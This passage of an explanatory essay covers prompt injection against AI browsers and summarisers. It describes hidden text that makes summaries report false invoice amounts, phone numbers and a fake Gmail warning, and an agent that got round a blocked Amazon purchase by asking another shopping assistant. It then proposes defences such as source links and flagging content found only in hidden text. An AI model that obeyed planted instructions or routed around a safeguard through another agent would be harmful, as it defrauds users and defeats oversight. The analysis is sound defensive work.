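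According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests for approval can tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve. Someone who has already clicked "allow" many times may not read the next request.

A limit on one agent can also fail when that agent can ask another to act for it. In Zenity's tests, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to do it, and the purchase went through.

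Limits on the browser's actions would protect the reader of the detective thread from the theft, but they would not stop the browser from showing her the sentence telling her to ring a number, because showing her a summary is what it is supposed to do.

### Summarisers without tools

A summariser can cause harm even if it has no tools. The one in Gibney's test for Forcepoint had none, but someone who paid the false invoice amount it reported would lose money. The false Gmail warning needed no tools either. IlSoftware.it's *Browser AI sotto attacco* relays the view of Forcepoint researchers that a browser which only summarises is low risk, which is reasonable if the worry is stolen accounts.

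A summariser without tools can also leak data if its interface loads images from the attacker's server, as ChatGPT's did in Permiso's demonstration. Developers can prevent this by blocking such images.

Figueroa proposes an interface that would separate the AI's own words from quoted source material and let the user ask why a particular line is in the summary. He gives no design or test, but each sentence of the summary could link to the passage it came from. A link beside the Gmail warning would lead to the sender's email and show that the warning did not come from Google. In the invoice case, the link beside the false amount would lead to the hidden passage.

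When a summary links to hidden text, the interface would have to display that text and label it as hidden, because a link that only scrolled to the source would take the user to a blank space or a grey bar. Software outside the model should also create the links by matching the summary against the input, since a model that has followed a planted instruction might cite the wrong passage.

A program could use the same matching to give a warning without waiting for a click. If an amount or telephone number in the summary appears only in hidden text, the interface could mark it. This would have caught Gibney's false amount, which was nowhere in the visible email. On the detective thread, it would mark the planted telephone number and the name of the killer, if people discussed it only behind spoiler tags. Marking an honest comment harms the reader much less than deleting it.

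Links cannot help when a summary leaves something out, because there is no sentence to attach them to. Gibney's summaries also omitted the deadline in the visible email. Links cannot show whether a claim is true, either. A reader who follows the link for the supposed break-in at the streaming service learns that an anonymous commenter made the claim behind a spoiler tag, but she still has to check with the service, using a telephone number she found somewhere else.
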